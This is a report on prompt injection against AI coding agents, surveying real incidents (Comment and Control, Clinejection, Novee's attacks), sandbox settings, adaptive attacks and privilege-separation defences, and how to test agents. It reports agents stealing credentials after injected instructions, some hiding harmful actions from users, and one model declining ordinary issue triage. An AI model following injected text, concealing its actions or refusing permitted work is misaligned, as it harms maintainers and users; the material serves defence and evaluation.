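| The three defences above together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Only trusted contributors can start the agent | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| All four defences together | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Agent can comment but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |

The setting that stops checkout from saving the token takes one line and had no downside in these tests, so there is little reason not to use it. But it doesn't protect the model's API key, which one of the Gemini attacks took from the memory of a running process.

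Limiting the agent's tools stopped the thefts but none of the attacks on its judgement, because the agent can overlook a flaw without using a shell. Preventing the agent from merging stops automatic merges, but a maintainer who trusts the misleading review may still merge the change.

The author filter stopped every attack in the test, partly because they all came from untrusted accounts. It also denies outside contributors the automated review the workflow was supposed to give them. A maintainer could instead approve each run before it starts, but this doesn't limit what the agent does afterward.

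Removing Markdown files may become less effective as vendors add other ways to configure their agents. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports tools written in Python and TypeScript. GitInject did not test attacks through these files.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three widely used agents, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. He named the method Comment and Control because GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen credentials. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of his account, gives these details:

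| Agent | Where the instructions were | Where the credentials appeared | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | A comment and the job's log | Anthropic blocked one command and expanded its security guidance |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | A public comment | Google accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | Hidden text in an issue | A file in Copilot's pull request | GitHub called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

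Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, but said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic's fix removed the command that Guan used to list running programs. Guan points out that another ordinary command gives the same information, and he recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of blocking each dangerous one.

As in Trail of Bits' attack on Copilot, a maintainer had to assign the issue to the agent and would have seen only a harmless request. Guan put the instructions in an HTML comment. GitHub's filter should have removed them, but they still reached the model. Either the filter had changed since August 2025 or it did not cover this route.

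GitHub had three further protections, and Guan got past all of them. One removed secrets from the shell's environment, but other programs on the same machine still held them. A scanner checked Copilot's changes for tokens, but it matched their usual format and missed them in another encoding. The firewall allowed traffic to GitHub, as it had in Trail of Bits' attack.

These demonstrations show that the attacks can work on real products, but they give no success rates. In GitInject, Claude models refused a similar theft when the instruction came in a pull request's description. The two tests used different Claude workflows, so the refusals don't establish that the problem is fixed in newer models.

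### Clinejection

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to sort new issues. Seventeen days earlier, the security company Aikido had published a warning about this kind of workflow under the name PromptPwnd. BeyondMachines reports that the problem affected at least five Fortune 500 companies.

Cline's workflow ran Claude Code with a shell, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, traces how an issue title could lead from there to the credentials for publishing Cline:

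1. The workflow put the title into the prompt, and an instruction in it could make the agent install an attacker's package.
2. Installing the package ran the attacker's code on the runner.
3. That code could replace files in a cache that the project's workflows shared.
4. The workflow for nightly releases would load those files and run them alongside its publishing tokens.
5. Those tokens could also publish the normal versions of Cline, which had about five million installs.

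The issue-sorting job could only read the code and write to issues, but an attacker could reach the publishing tokens through the shared cache. Checking the job's permissions alone would not have revealed this path. The attacker had to manipulate the model only once, to get the package installed. After that, ordinary code could carry out the remaining steps.

Khan tested the first part on a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 installed his package every time. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company before publishing on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes, according to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

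Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, a site that distributes JavaScript packages. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on users' machines. The version remained available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

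The token was stolen, but it is less certain that the thief got it by injecting instructions into an issue. Khan found signs of a poisoned cache in nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February, before he published. He calls the issue-sorting workflow the most obvious way in, though he could not confirm that the thief used it. The AI Incident Database also lists the cache attack as suspected. Most users have the editor extensions, and Rizwan found no unauthorised versions of those.

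Cline no longer uses caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens and tests whether old credentials have stopped working. It says any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell.

### One run that steers the next

On 5 August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on the repositories where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop their own coding agents. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged used the agents' default configurations and stole secrets from the vendors' repositories.

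Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026) gives a narrower account of what happened at OpenAI. An issue opened by a stranger was enough to run code on Anthropic's and Google's runners, but at OpenAI it gave the attacker control of the next scheduled agent run. I would rely on this account because it separates the results at the three companies.

PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* explains that the Gemini flaw also let a malicious settings file run commands on the machine before the sandbox started, so the sandbox couldn't contain them. The flaw affected Gemini CLI before version 0.39.1 and Google's GitHub Action before 0.1.22. SC Media describes a second flaw for Claude Code, which let an attacker smuggle out data in requests to a Hugging Face repository.

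OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues ran in several passes, and PointGuard AI reports that an attacker's instructions survived from one pass to the next. No one had confirmed widespread use of any of these attacks when Novee disclosed them.

Persistence weakens defences that check who wrote the text. The first run reads an issue from a stranger, but the second may read a comment, list or file that the project's own agent produced. A filter that accepts text only from project members might let that output through. Starting each run on a clean machine doesn't help either if the workflow saves the earlier output elsewhere and reloads it.

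The Cline attack also passed from one job to another, but it used code in a cache, while OpenAI's case needed only text. A project that disables shared caches has closed the route used against Cline but may still be vulnerable to attacks that spread through text.

### From a sub-agent's report to the orchestrator

Sub-agents can pass instructions along in much the same way within a single run. In the three-way split of the Django login issue, the explorer might open a test file where an attacker has written that the project no longer needs the password hasher. The explorer might then report this as a fact about the code, and the orchestrator could copy it into the fixer's assignment.

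The instruction looks more legitimate each time one agent passes it to another. The explorer could see which file it came from, but the orchestrator receives it in a report from its own sub-agent, and the fixer receives it as an order from the orchestrator.

Codex's ranking of messages may make this worse. Daniel Vaughan's *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a summary of a research paper, says that Codex gives a sub-agent's task description the same rank as a user's request. Text from a file normally enters the prompt as tool output, but it gains that higher rank if the main agent copies it into the description. Similarly, if tool output changes one of Codex's persistent goals, the changed goal returns with the user's rank on every later turn. Scheduled automations also get this rank, and Codex doesn't check where their text came from.

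A higher rank gives an instruction more influence, but the model can still refuse it. So although Daniel Vaughan describes routes that exist in a deployed product, he doesn't establish how often an attack through them would succeed. The evidence for spread through CI workflows is stronger because it includes live tests, demonstrations on the vendors' own repositories and a real theft. My Django example is only an illustration.

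Instructions can also spread through files, without appearing in any report. A sub-agent might write an instruction file that another agent loads later. The hostile package described in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* did something similar, after first checking whether it was running inside Codex. A developer who tested the package by hand might have seen nothing unusual.

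Changes to settings files may take effect even sooner. In another post, Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes an attack in which the agent changes its own configuration file and the scaffold reloads it before the current turn ends. In a related attack, someone publishes a skill with the same name as an existing one, and the scaffold silently drops the original.

An attacker could also add a project-defined sub-agent that replaces Codex's built-in explorer, changing the explorer's instructions for every later run. Sub-agent definitions are TOML files, so removing Markdown files from the checkout would leave them in place. Codex's memory feature could carry a planted instruction into later sessions.

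### Whether extra agents make an attack harder

GitInject, Comment and Control and Novee's demonstrations didn't compare a single agent with a team of coder, reviewer and tester under the same attack, so they can't show whether a team raises or lowers the attack success rate. Other results suggest that the effect depends on the attack and on what each agent reads.

A reviewer can help when the attacker is trying to get a vulnerability into the patch. Suppose the coder follows the attacker's instructions in 40% of runs and the reviewer misses 30% of the flaws, about the share missed in tests by Sun and colleagues. If the reviewer's misses are independent of what fooled the coder, about 12% of runs would end with an undetected vulnerability.

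That independence disappears if both agents load the same poisoned instruction file. GitInject's reviewer found the timing leak without the file but missed it in every run with the file. If both agents loaded the file, the rate would stay close to 40% and the review would add almost nothing. A reviewer should therefore take its instructions from the version of the project that the maintainers have already accepted.

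A reviewer that reads the finished patch is too late to prevent credential theft. Adding agents can increase the risk if each one reads outside text and has access to the same secrets. If each of four agents had an independent 5% chance of following injected instructions, at least one would do so in about 19% of runs.

An agent whose only job is to run the full test suite could be particularly exposed. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, planted test code stole a file far more often when the user asked Codex to run the tests than when the user asked it to fix a bug. Giving testing to a separate agent may therefore turn a bug-fix request into the riskier request to run tests. That agent would keep most of its value as a tester if it ran on a machine without credentials or network access.

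## Limiting what an injected instruction can do

A testing agent without credentials or network access may still follow an attacker's instruction, but it has little to steal and nowhere to send it. Controls like these assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and they limit the damage. Each control suits a different kind of harm:

| Harm | Control that addresses it | What the control leaves open |
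|---|---|---|
| A backdoor in the patch | Reviewing and testing the patch | Flaws that the reviewers and tests miss |
| Stolen secrets, such as passwords and access tokens | Keeping them off the machine while the agent works | Secrets that the task needs |
| Private data sent out, such as source code | Closing the network, or all but a few addresses | The permitted addresses, and the patch |
| A lasting change to the agent's instructions | Making settings and instruction files read-only | Files that the protection doesn't cover |

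A sandbox can't stop the first harm, because the agent's job is to write the patch. To fix the Django login issue, the agent has to edit `backends.py`, and the operating system can't distinguish a line that skips a useless query from one that accepts any password. Security checks on the finished patch catch some of these flaws. The patch can also carry secrets out of a sandbox, as happened when Guan got Copilot to put credentials in a pull request.

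### What Codex may change

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes for Codex on a developer's machine:

| Mode | What Codex can do without asking |
|---|---|
| `read-only` | Inspect files |
| `workspace-write` | Read files, edit those in the workspace and run routine commands there |
| `danger-full-access` | Anything the user's account can do, with no sandbox |

The workspace is the current folder plus temporary folders such as `/tmp`. In a folder under version control, Codex recommends `workspace-write`.

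The limits also apply to any program that a command starts, including package managers and test runners, so they work even when the model hasn't noticed an attack. With the network closed, the planted test code in the study by Zhu and colleagues could still have run, but it couldn't have sent the stolen file to a server.

These modes restrict writing much more than reading, so keeping a password file out of the prompt requires a separate rule that denies access to it.

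Codex's Linux sandbox may not work inside a Docker container, where SWE-bench agents usually run. In that case, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* suggests relying on the container for isolation and giving Codex full access inside it. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials, and advises using this setup only with trusted repositories. An evaluator testing attacks this way should use credentials that would do little harm if stolen and are easy to cancel.

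### Where data can go

Commands have no network access by default. If the user turns it on for `workspace-write`, commands can reach any address unless the user also enables `network_proxy`, a separate feature that applies the domain rules and is off by default. Without that feature, a list of permitted sites has no effect.

With both settings on, commands can reach only the sites the user allows. A rule for `example.com` covers only that domain, and a rule for `*.example.com` covers its subdomains. Deny rules override allow rules. Codex also blocks addresses on the local machine and private networks unless the user makes an exception.

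A permitted site can still receive stolen data if strangers can store files there, which is how Trail of Bits got past Copilot's firewall. The rules also depend on the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into addresses. Codex checks that a permitted name doesn't lead to a private address, but an attacker who controls the name can change its address between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

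OpenAI (2026) has published part of the configuration it uses for its own staff. Staff can't select full access, and their web searches use only OpenAI's cache. The rules allow traffic to OpenAI's domains and a Microsoft login page, block the text-sharing site Pastebin, and require approval for unfamiliar domains. A few read-only commands, such as viewing a pull request, can run outside the sandbox without approval. These commands bring text into the prompt that a stranger may have written.

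### Secrets in the cloud version

Codex's cloud version runs each task in two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install dependencies and has access to any secrets the developer has configured, such as passwords. Codex then removes the secrets before starting the agent, so an injected instruction can't make the agent reveal them. The agent runs offline by default.

This doesn't protect the secrets from a hostile package that the project already depends on, because the package's installation code runs during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available. The agent also can't run any test that needs a real password. A developer's own machine has no such separation, though OpenAI has its staff keep Codex's login credentials in the operating system's keyring instead of an ordinary file.

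### Changes that outlast the run

In `workspace-write` mode, Codex makes three folders inside the workspace read-only: `.git`, which holds the project's history and can hold scripts that git runs automatically; `.codex`, which holds settings and custom sub-agents; and `.agents`, where projects can keep skills. This blocks several ways of changing the agent's later behaviour. Codex also has to ask before it commits its work, because a commit writes to `.git`.

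AGENTS.md isn't on the list. It is an ordinary project file, so a command in the default sandbox can create or change it, as the hostile package in NVIDIA's demonstration did. OpenAI describes the protection of `.codex` and `.agents` only for folders that already exist, so a command may be able to create either one in a project that lacks it. Developers should check for new or changed instruction files before starting another run, even if the agent's summary doesn't mention any.

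### When Codex asks

The sandbox limits what Codex can do, and the approval policy determines when it asks the user for approval. Under `on-request`, it asks before leaving the sandbox. Under `untrusted`, it also asks before running any command that isn't on a list of known-safe ones. Under `never`, it doesn't ask, but it still can't leave the sandbox, so `never` combined with the `read-only` sandbox is a reasonable choice for an unattended CI job.

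A person who has to approve dozens of harmless commands will soon stop reading them, so OpenAI presents the sandbox partly as a way to reduce the number of requests. A model can review the requests instead, although it can also make mistakes. Under `on-request`, edits inside the workspace need no approval, so Codex can put a backdoor in `backends.py` without either reviewer seeing a request.

### Models trained to resist injections

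Developers also try to make the model less likely to follow injected instructions. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks and is rewarded when they succeed. OpenAI had GPT-Red and human attackers target GPT-5.1 in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

This training seems to help. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's tests, which cover code repositories and tool responses among other channels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Astra's resistance at 99.79%, or an attack success rate of 0.21%. However, these tests use GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers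 who use other methods.

The security company Gray Swan provides an outside test with attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. OpenAI used a set of 1,810 of these attacks. For Claude Opus 5, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from Anthropic's system card. These are the chances that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

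| Model | OpenAI's card | Anthropic's card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not given | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not given | 2.0% |

The cards' figures for Sol differ by seven points, probably because the tests used different attacks or settings. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore aren't comparable, though results within each card are.

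The risk also depends on the environment the agent works in. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A coding agent that gains a browser may therefore be much easier to attack than expected from its coding results.

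Newer models have also become better at resisting injected instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. It also notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest model scores above 97% on several of OpenAI's tests for attacks on browsing and developer tools. OpenAI calls those tests saturated, meaning they can no longer show much improvement. In a separate ten-task test on a Codex command-line agent running GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-Red caused more data leaks than GPT-5.5 did when simply prompted to attack. Ten tasks are too few for a precise rate, but the result shows that the choice of attacker affects the score.

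### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Another approach is to put a detector in front of the agent, usually a small model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Developers normally test the detector on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can change an attack until it gets through.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers of that kind. Their automated attacks worked in a loop: propose some wordings, score them against the defended system, keep the best and use them to write the next batch. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences. The 12 include defences against users who ask for harmful content, but the seven in this table address prompt injection:

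| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | not given | 71% |
| Three other detectors | Detect suspicious text | not given | above 90% |

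Spotlighting resembles the boundary markers that gave little protection in IssueTrojanBench. The detectors failed partly because a successful injection can look like an ordinary office rule, and a detector strict enough to block it would also block a lot of harmless text. This would be a particular problem with bug reports, which consist largely of requests.

Human attackers did better than the automated search. On a shared set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the humans, taken together, succeeded in all of them. OpenAI found that GPT-Red beat human attackers, but the two results don't contradict each other because the tests used different attackers, models and ways of counting.

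Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers more help than a stranger on an issue tracker would normally have. The attackers had ample computing power and, when attacking detectors, could see the detector's confidence after each attempt. But a stranger can get similar feedback by running an open-source detector, and can practise privately on a commercial agent. The models in the study are also from 2025 or earlier, so the reported attack success rates may be too high for current models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested.

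A detector can still be worth running because it takes little compute and stops careless attackers. But a developer shouldn't give an agent more authority because its detector scored well on a fixed set of attacks.

### One model reads and another acts

Privilege separation limits what an attack can do even when it fools a model. In 2023 Willison proposed the simplest version for language models, the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model chooses the actions and never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Its answers go into variables that the privileged model can pass along but can't read.

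*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) explains why this suits some jobs better than others. To summarise an email, the privileged model only has to request a summary and show the user the sealed result, but to fix a bug it needs a description of the bug. On the Django issue, it would have the whole repository but nothing to indicate that the login code was faulty.

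CaMeL extends the pattern by having the privileged model first write the whole plan as a short program, based only on the user's request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the program uses a restricted form of Python, and that CaMeL checks each tool call against rules about where its data came from. These checks allow finer control than a sandbox: if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can email a private file, whereas CaMeL can block emails containing that file and still permit others.

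The plan is poorly suited to repair because the model writes it before seeing any outside text. An agent working on the login issue may learn from the code that some sites fill in the username late, and then change its approach. A fixed plan can't allow for this unless the model expected it when writing the plan. The plan could also have the quarantined model write the patch, which would then be applied unread. An attacker couldn't add a step to that plan, but could still get a backdoor into the patch, because the model writing it would have read the attack.

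Sources differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the reduction comparatively modest on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, and says that CaMeL is much more secure there than simpler defences such as spotlighting. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that it stopped every attack but completed only 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent. They were promoting a rival design, and they had cut the number of retries from ten to three to save money. But they also cite a figure of about 35% from CaMeL's original paper, so the reduced retries probably explain only a small part of the gap between CaMeL and the undefended agent.

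### Passing numbers instead of text

Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model send the privileged one only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. Because these types exclude free text, they can't carry an instruction.

Their bug-fixing agent works in four steps:

1. A quarantined agent reads the issue, explores the repository and returns a category for the bug, an estimate of how large the fix is, and a list of suspicious places in the code. It identifies each file by its number in a sorted list.
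2. A planner that hasn't seen the issue receives this list and writes three possible plans.
3. A judge that has seen the issue picks a plan, and returns only its number.
4. An ordinary mini-SWE-agent receives the list and the chosen plan, and writes the patch.

On the Django issue, the quarantined agent could report a performance bug in the lines that contain `authenticate`, but it couldn't explain that the problem is a query for a user with no username. A planner given only this category might decide to remove the slowest step in the function, the password hasher, which would reopen the timing leak. The judge could reject that plan, but only if one of the other two plans was better.

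Jacob and colleagues tested the design on 180 issues from SWE-bench Lite. Each attack added an instruction to the end of the issue, telling the agent to create an unrelated file. Without a defence, GPT-5.2 resolved 68.3% of the issues and followed the attacker's instruction in 98.9% of the attacked runs. With the defence, the attack never worked, but the agent resolved only 45.0% of the issues, 42 fewer than without it. That is a large loss for a project that seldom faces an attack.

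An attacker can still mislead the agent by describing a bug that doesn't exist or pointing to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues don't count this as prompt injection, since the agent is still doing the user's task, but they acknowledge it can make the agent less useful.

### Twin Agent

The design by Hu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, allows text to pass but keeps it short. They divide what an agent knows into trusted text *T*, untrusted text *U* and the history of the run *I*. A policy π, which here means a model and its prompt, turns these into the next action *A*:

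```text
Ordinary agent:     A = π(T, U, I)

No communication:   A = π(T, nothing, I)

Twin Agent:         H = π_explore(T, U, I)    with length(H) ≤ b
                    A = π_safe(T, H, I)
```

In Twin Agent, the Explore Agent reads the untrusted text *U* but can't act. Before each action, it can send the Safe Agent a hint *H* of at most *b* characters. The Safe Agent acts on the hint and the trusted text without seeing *U*. It is meant to choose nearly the same action as an ordinary agent that had read everything.

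A short hint can be enough because the Explore Agent also receives the Safe Agent's history *I* and only has to supply what is missing for the next step. On the Django issue, its first hint might be the 79-character "ModelBackend.authenticate() queries the DB even if username or password is None". If the Safe Agent then put its check too early, the next hint could mention the sites where people log in by email. By contrast, the quarantined agent in the design by Jacob and colleagues has to decide what to report before the repair begins.

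Hu and colleagues made a benchmark called SWE-bench-injected from 232 debugging instances in Lite. They added an instruction to each issue to write a secret code to a file or delete an existing file. Here are their results next to those of Jacob and colleagues, all with GPT-5.2:

| Design | Instances | Resolved rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, Jacob and colleagues | 180 | 68.3% | 98.9% |
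| Numbers and fixed choices only | 180 | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary agent, Hu and colleagues | 232 | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two agents, no communication | 232 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent, 100-character hints | 232 | 62.5% | 0.0% |

The two papers used different selections from Lite, so each defence should be compared with the ordinary agent in its own paper. Twin Agent resolved about three more instances than the ordinary agent, which could easily be chance, so it did not measurably reduce the number of repairs on this test. It cost about twice as much per instance.

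When Hu and colleagues varied the limit on hint length between 50 and 200 characters, longer hints led to more repairs but more successful attacks. They used only 20 instances to measure the repairs, so the trend is more reliable than the exact limit of 100. The Safe Agent also includes a reminder that hints are untrusted and a detector that checks every hint and blocks suspicious ones.

### Whether short injections fail

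Twin Agent assumes that nobody can write an injection that is short enough to fit in a hint, gets past the detector and persuades the Safe Agent. Hu and colleagues tested this with an attacker that knew the design. An attacking model wrote a hint for the Safe Agent, saw the agent's response and whether the detector had blocked the hint, and revised it, for up to 100 rounds. It did this ten times for each of the two attack goals. None of the 20 resulting hints made the Safe Agent carry out the attack in its next action.

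They then put an instruction in the issue telling the Explore Agent to copy one of these hints word for word. The agent obeyed every time, so the attacker had full control of what it sent. Over complete runs, malicious hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 instances. The Safe Agent usually checked them against the code and went on to look for the real bug, but it carried out the attack in 11 of the 232 instances (4.7%).

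Hu and colleagues reran those 11 instances five times each, and none of the 55 runs failed. They conclude that the failures were random. But an attacker can exploit random failures by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 51% of the time. The reruns suggest a lower chance for those instances, but with only 55 runs, it could still be as high as 5%.

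A stronger attacker might do better. Hu and colleagues optimised the hints for a single action, because optimising over a whole run would have taken too much compute. The limit also applies to each hint separately, so 30 hints could carry 3,000 characters. If the Safe Agent keeps earlier hints in its history, an attacker who controls the Explore Agent could spread a long argument over many steps, which Hu and colleagues didn't test.

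On 60 finance and customer-service tasks from another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Agent, even fixed attacks succeeded twice against Twin Agent with GPT-5.2, compared with six times against the ordinary agent. Hu and colleagues say the design appears secure in tests but has no formal guarantee.

A hint can also be harmful without looking like an attack. A shortened version of the advice in FCV-Attack might well fit in 100 characters, and the Safe Agent could then write a vulnerable patch while doing what the user asked. Neither attack goal in SWE-bench-injected is related to the bug, so a success rate of zero there doesn't show that Twin Agent keeps backdoors out of patches.

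### Whether the repository is safe to read

On SWE-bench-injected, only the issue text is untrusted. But the Safe Agent reads the repository directly and sees the full output of every command, so an attacker who can write in a source file, a README or an error message doesn't have to fit instructions into a hint. The agent built by Jacob and colleagues has the same weakness, because its planner and its final agent both read the repository.

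The assumption is reasonable for the benchmark, where a stranger writes the issue and the maintainers have already accepted the code. It is much weaker when the agent installs new packages or works in an unfamiliar repository. It fails when the agent reviews a stranger's pull request, because the attacker wrote the files being reviewed.

Hu and colleagues could move repository files and command output into *U*, but the Safe Agent would then have to edit code it couldn't read. Their AgentDojo version treats all tool output as untrusted and allows hints of 200 characters, so its results give some idea of how this would affect task completion. Twin Agent completed 62.9% of the tasks there, compared with 61.9% for the ordinary agent, and the attack success rate fell from 41.5% to 0.1%. But on tasks in the chat service Slack, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. Completion could fall further in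 code repair, because an error trace or a function is often much longer than a chat message.

Moving the files into *U* also wouldn't stop planted test code, which runs whether or not a model reads it. The sandbox still has to contain that code, and if the agent's tests need network access, the code can use it to reach outside the sandbox.

A developer could divide the repository's contents between *T* and *U* by trusting files from the last commit the maintainers accepted and treating new files and dependencies as untrusted. The Safe Agent could then read nearly everything it needs to fix an ordinary bug, but to review a pull request, it would have to judge the changes from short hints written by an agent that the attacker may already control.

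## Testing an agent for repair and for resistance to injection

A defence that blocks every attack is of little use if the agent can no longer fix bugs, so a test has to measure repair and resistance on the same tasks. SWE-bench issues suit this because their hidden tests already show whether a repair worked. The tester only has to add an attack and a way to detect whether it succeeded.

### The procedure

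To test whether an agent can safely work on public issues like the Django login one, a developer first chooses the model, its reasoning effort, the scaffold, the tools, the sandbox and the approval policy, and keeps them the same in every run. These settings should match those the agent will have in real use, since results for an agent that asks before each command don't apply to one that runs unattended.

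The wording of the user's request also affects the result. Zhu and colleagues collected more than 1,200 prompts that people had posted on social media, had a model score them on 12 style features, and based the wordings in their test on the resulting clusters. A tester who writes every request in the same careful style may get a rate that doesn't apply to users who write in a hurry.

The next choice is the channel, which should be one that an outsider could really write to, such as a comment on the issue. The attacker's goal should be a harmless action that is easy to detect, such as creating an empty file with a unique name or revealing a fake password. Some of the goals should resemble the agent's normal work, because models are less likely to detect those. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested goals of this kind in a public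 competition with 15 coding scenarios. In one kind of attack, the goal was to make an agent add a backdoor while it fixed a bug.

Each task needs a clean version and an attacked version that differ only in the attacker's text. The agent runs several times on each version, each time in a fresh container. Testing a defence doubles the number of runs, because the agent has to attempt both versions with and without it.

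| Measure | Runs it comes from | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved rate, clean | Clean | How well the agent repairs code |
| Resolved rate, attacked | Attacked | How many repairs survive the attack |
| Attack success rate | Attacked | How often the agent does what the attacker wanted |
| Warning rate | Attacked | How often the agent tells the user about the attack |
| Refusal rate | Clean | How often the agent turns down a harmless task |

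The clean runs also help to identify successful attacks. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks they had found on GitHub, they gave each model the original text and a copy without the hidden part. They counted an action as a successful attack only if the same model hadn't taken it on the copy. This excluded ordinary steps, such as listing a folder, that their judge model had sometimes counted as successes. They had only one response per version, though, so a step that an agent sometimes takes without an injection could still be counted if it happened to appear only in the attacked run.

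Matching also makes small effects on repair easier to see. Suppose an agent resolves 60 of 100 issues in clean runs and 52 of 100 in attacked runs. If the two sets of issues were unrelated, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if both sets of runs use the same issues, and the agent loses ten repairs under attack and gains two, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

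Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. If the sandbox blocks a harmful command, the model has failed but the system hasn't, so it is best to count attempted and completed actions separately. For most attacks, Dziemian and colleagues counted a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final answer to the user. By that measure, 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Their other figures imply that it carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attacks and hid this in roughly a quarter of those cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro hid the action in about half of the cases where it carried one out.

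Finally, the attacks have to be tailored to the agent. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet using one set of office tasks, then tested them on a separate set. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest older attack. Because the test tasks were separate, the increase can't be due to attacks that work only on the tasks used to write them.

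### Five models with very different zeros

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. Real agents can approach this by refusing to work, as Nakibly and Babo's replay of 43 attacks shows:

| Model | Carried out the attack | Named the injection | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with the hidden text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
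| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |

Four of the models have the same attack success rate, but they would behave very differently for a maintainer. Opus 5.5 gave no answer to about half of the issues, so an attacker could stop it from sorting a bug report by adding a hidden instruction that it would never have followed. It also gave no answer to six of the issues after Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden text. Haiku 5.5 almost always answered and often told the maintainer about the attack. Terra usually ignored the attack without mentioning it, which protects that run but leaves the malicious issue in place for the next agent.

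The models had imitation tools and gave only one response each, so the replay does not show whether they would have finished the work.

### CodeIPI

*CodeIPI* measures both repair and resistance to injection. It is part of Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that run on software from the UK AI Security Institute. CodeIPI has 45 small bug-fixing tasks, 35 with an injected instruction and 10 without. The instruction is in the issue text in ten tasks, a code comment in ten, the README in ten and a configuration file in five.

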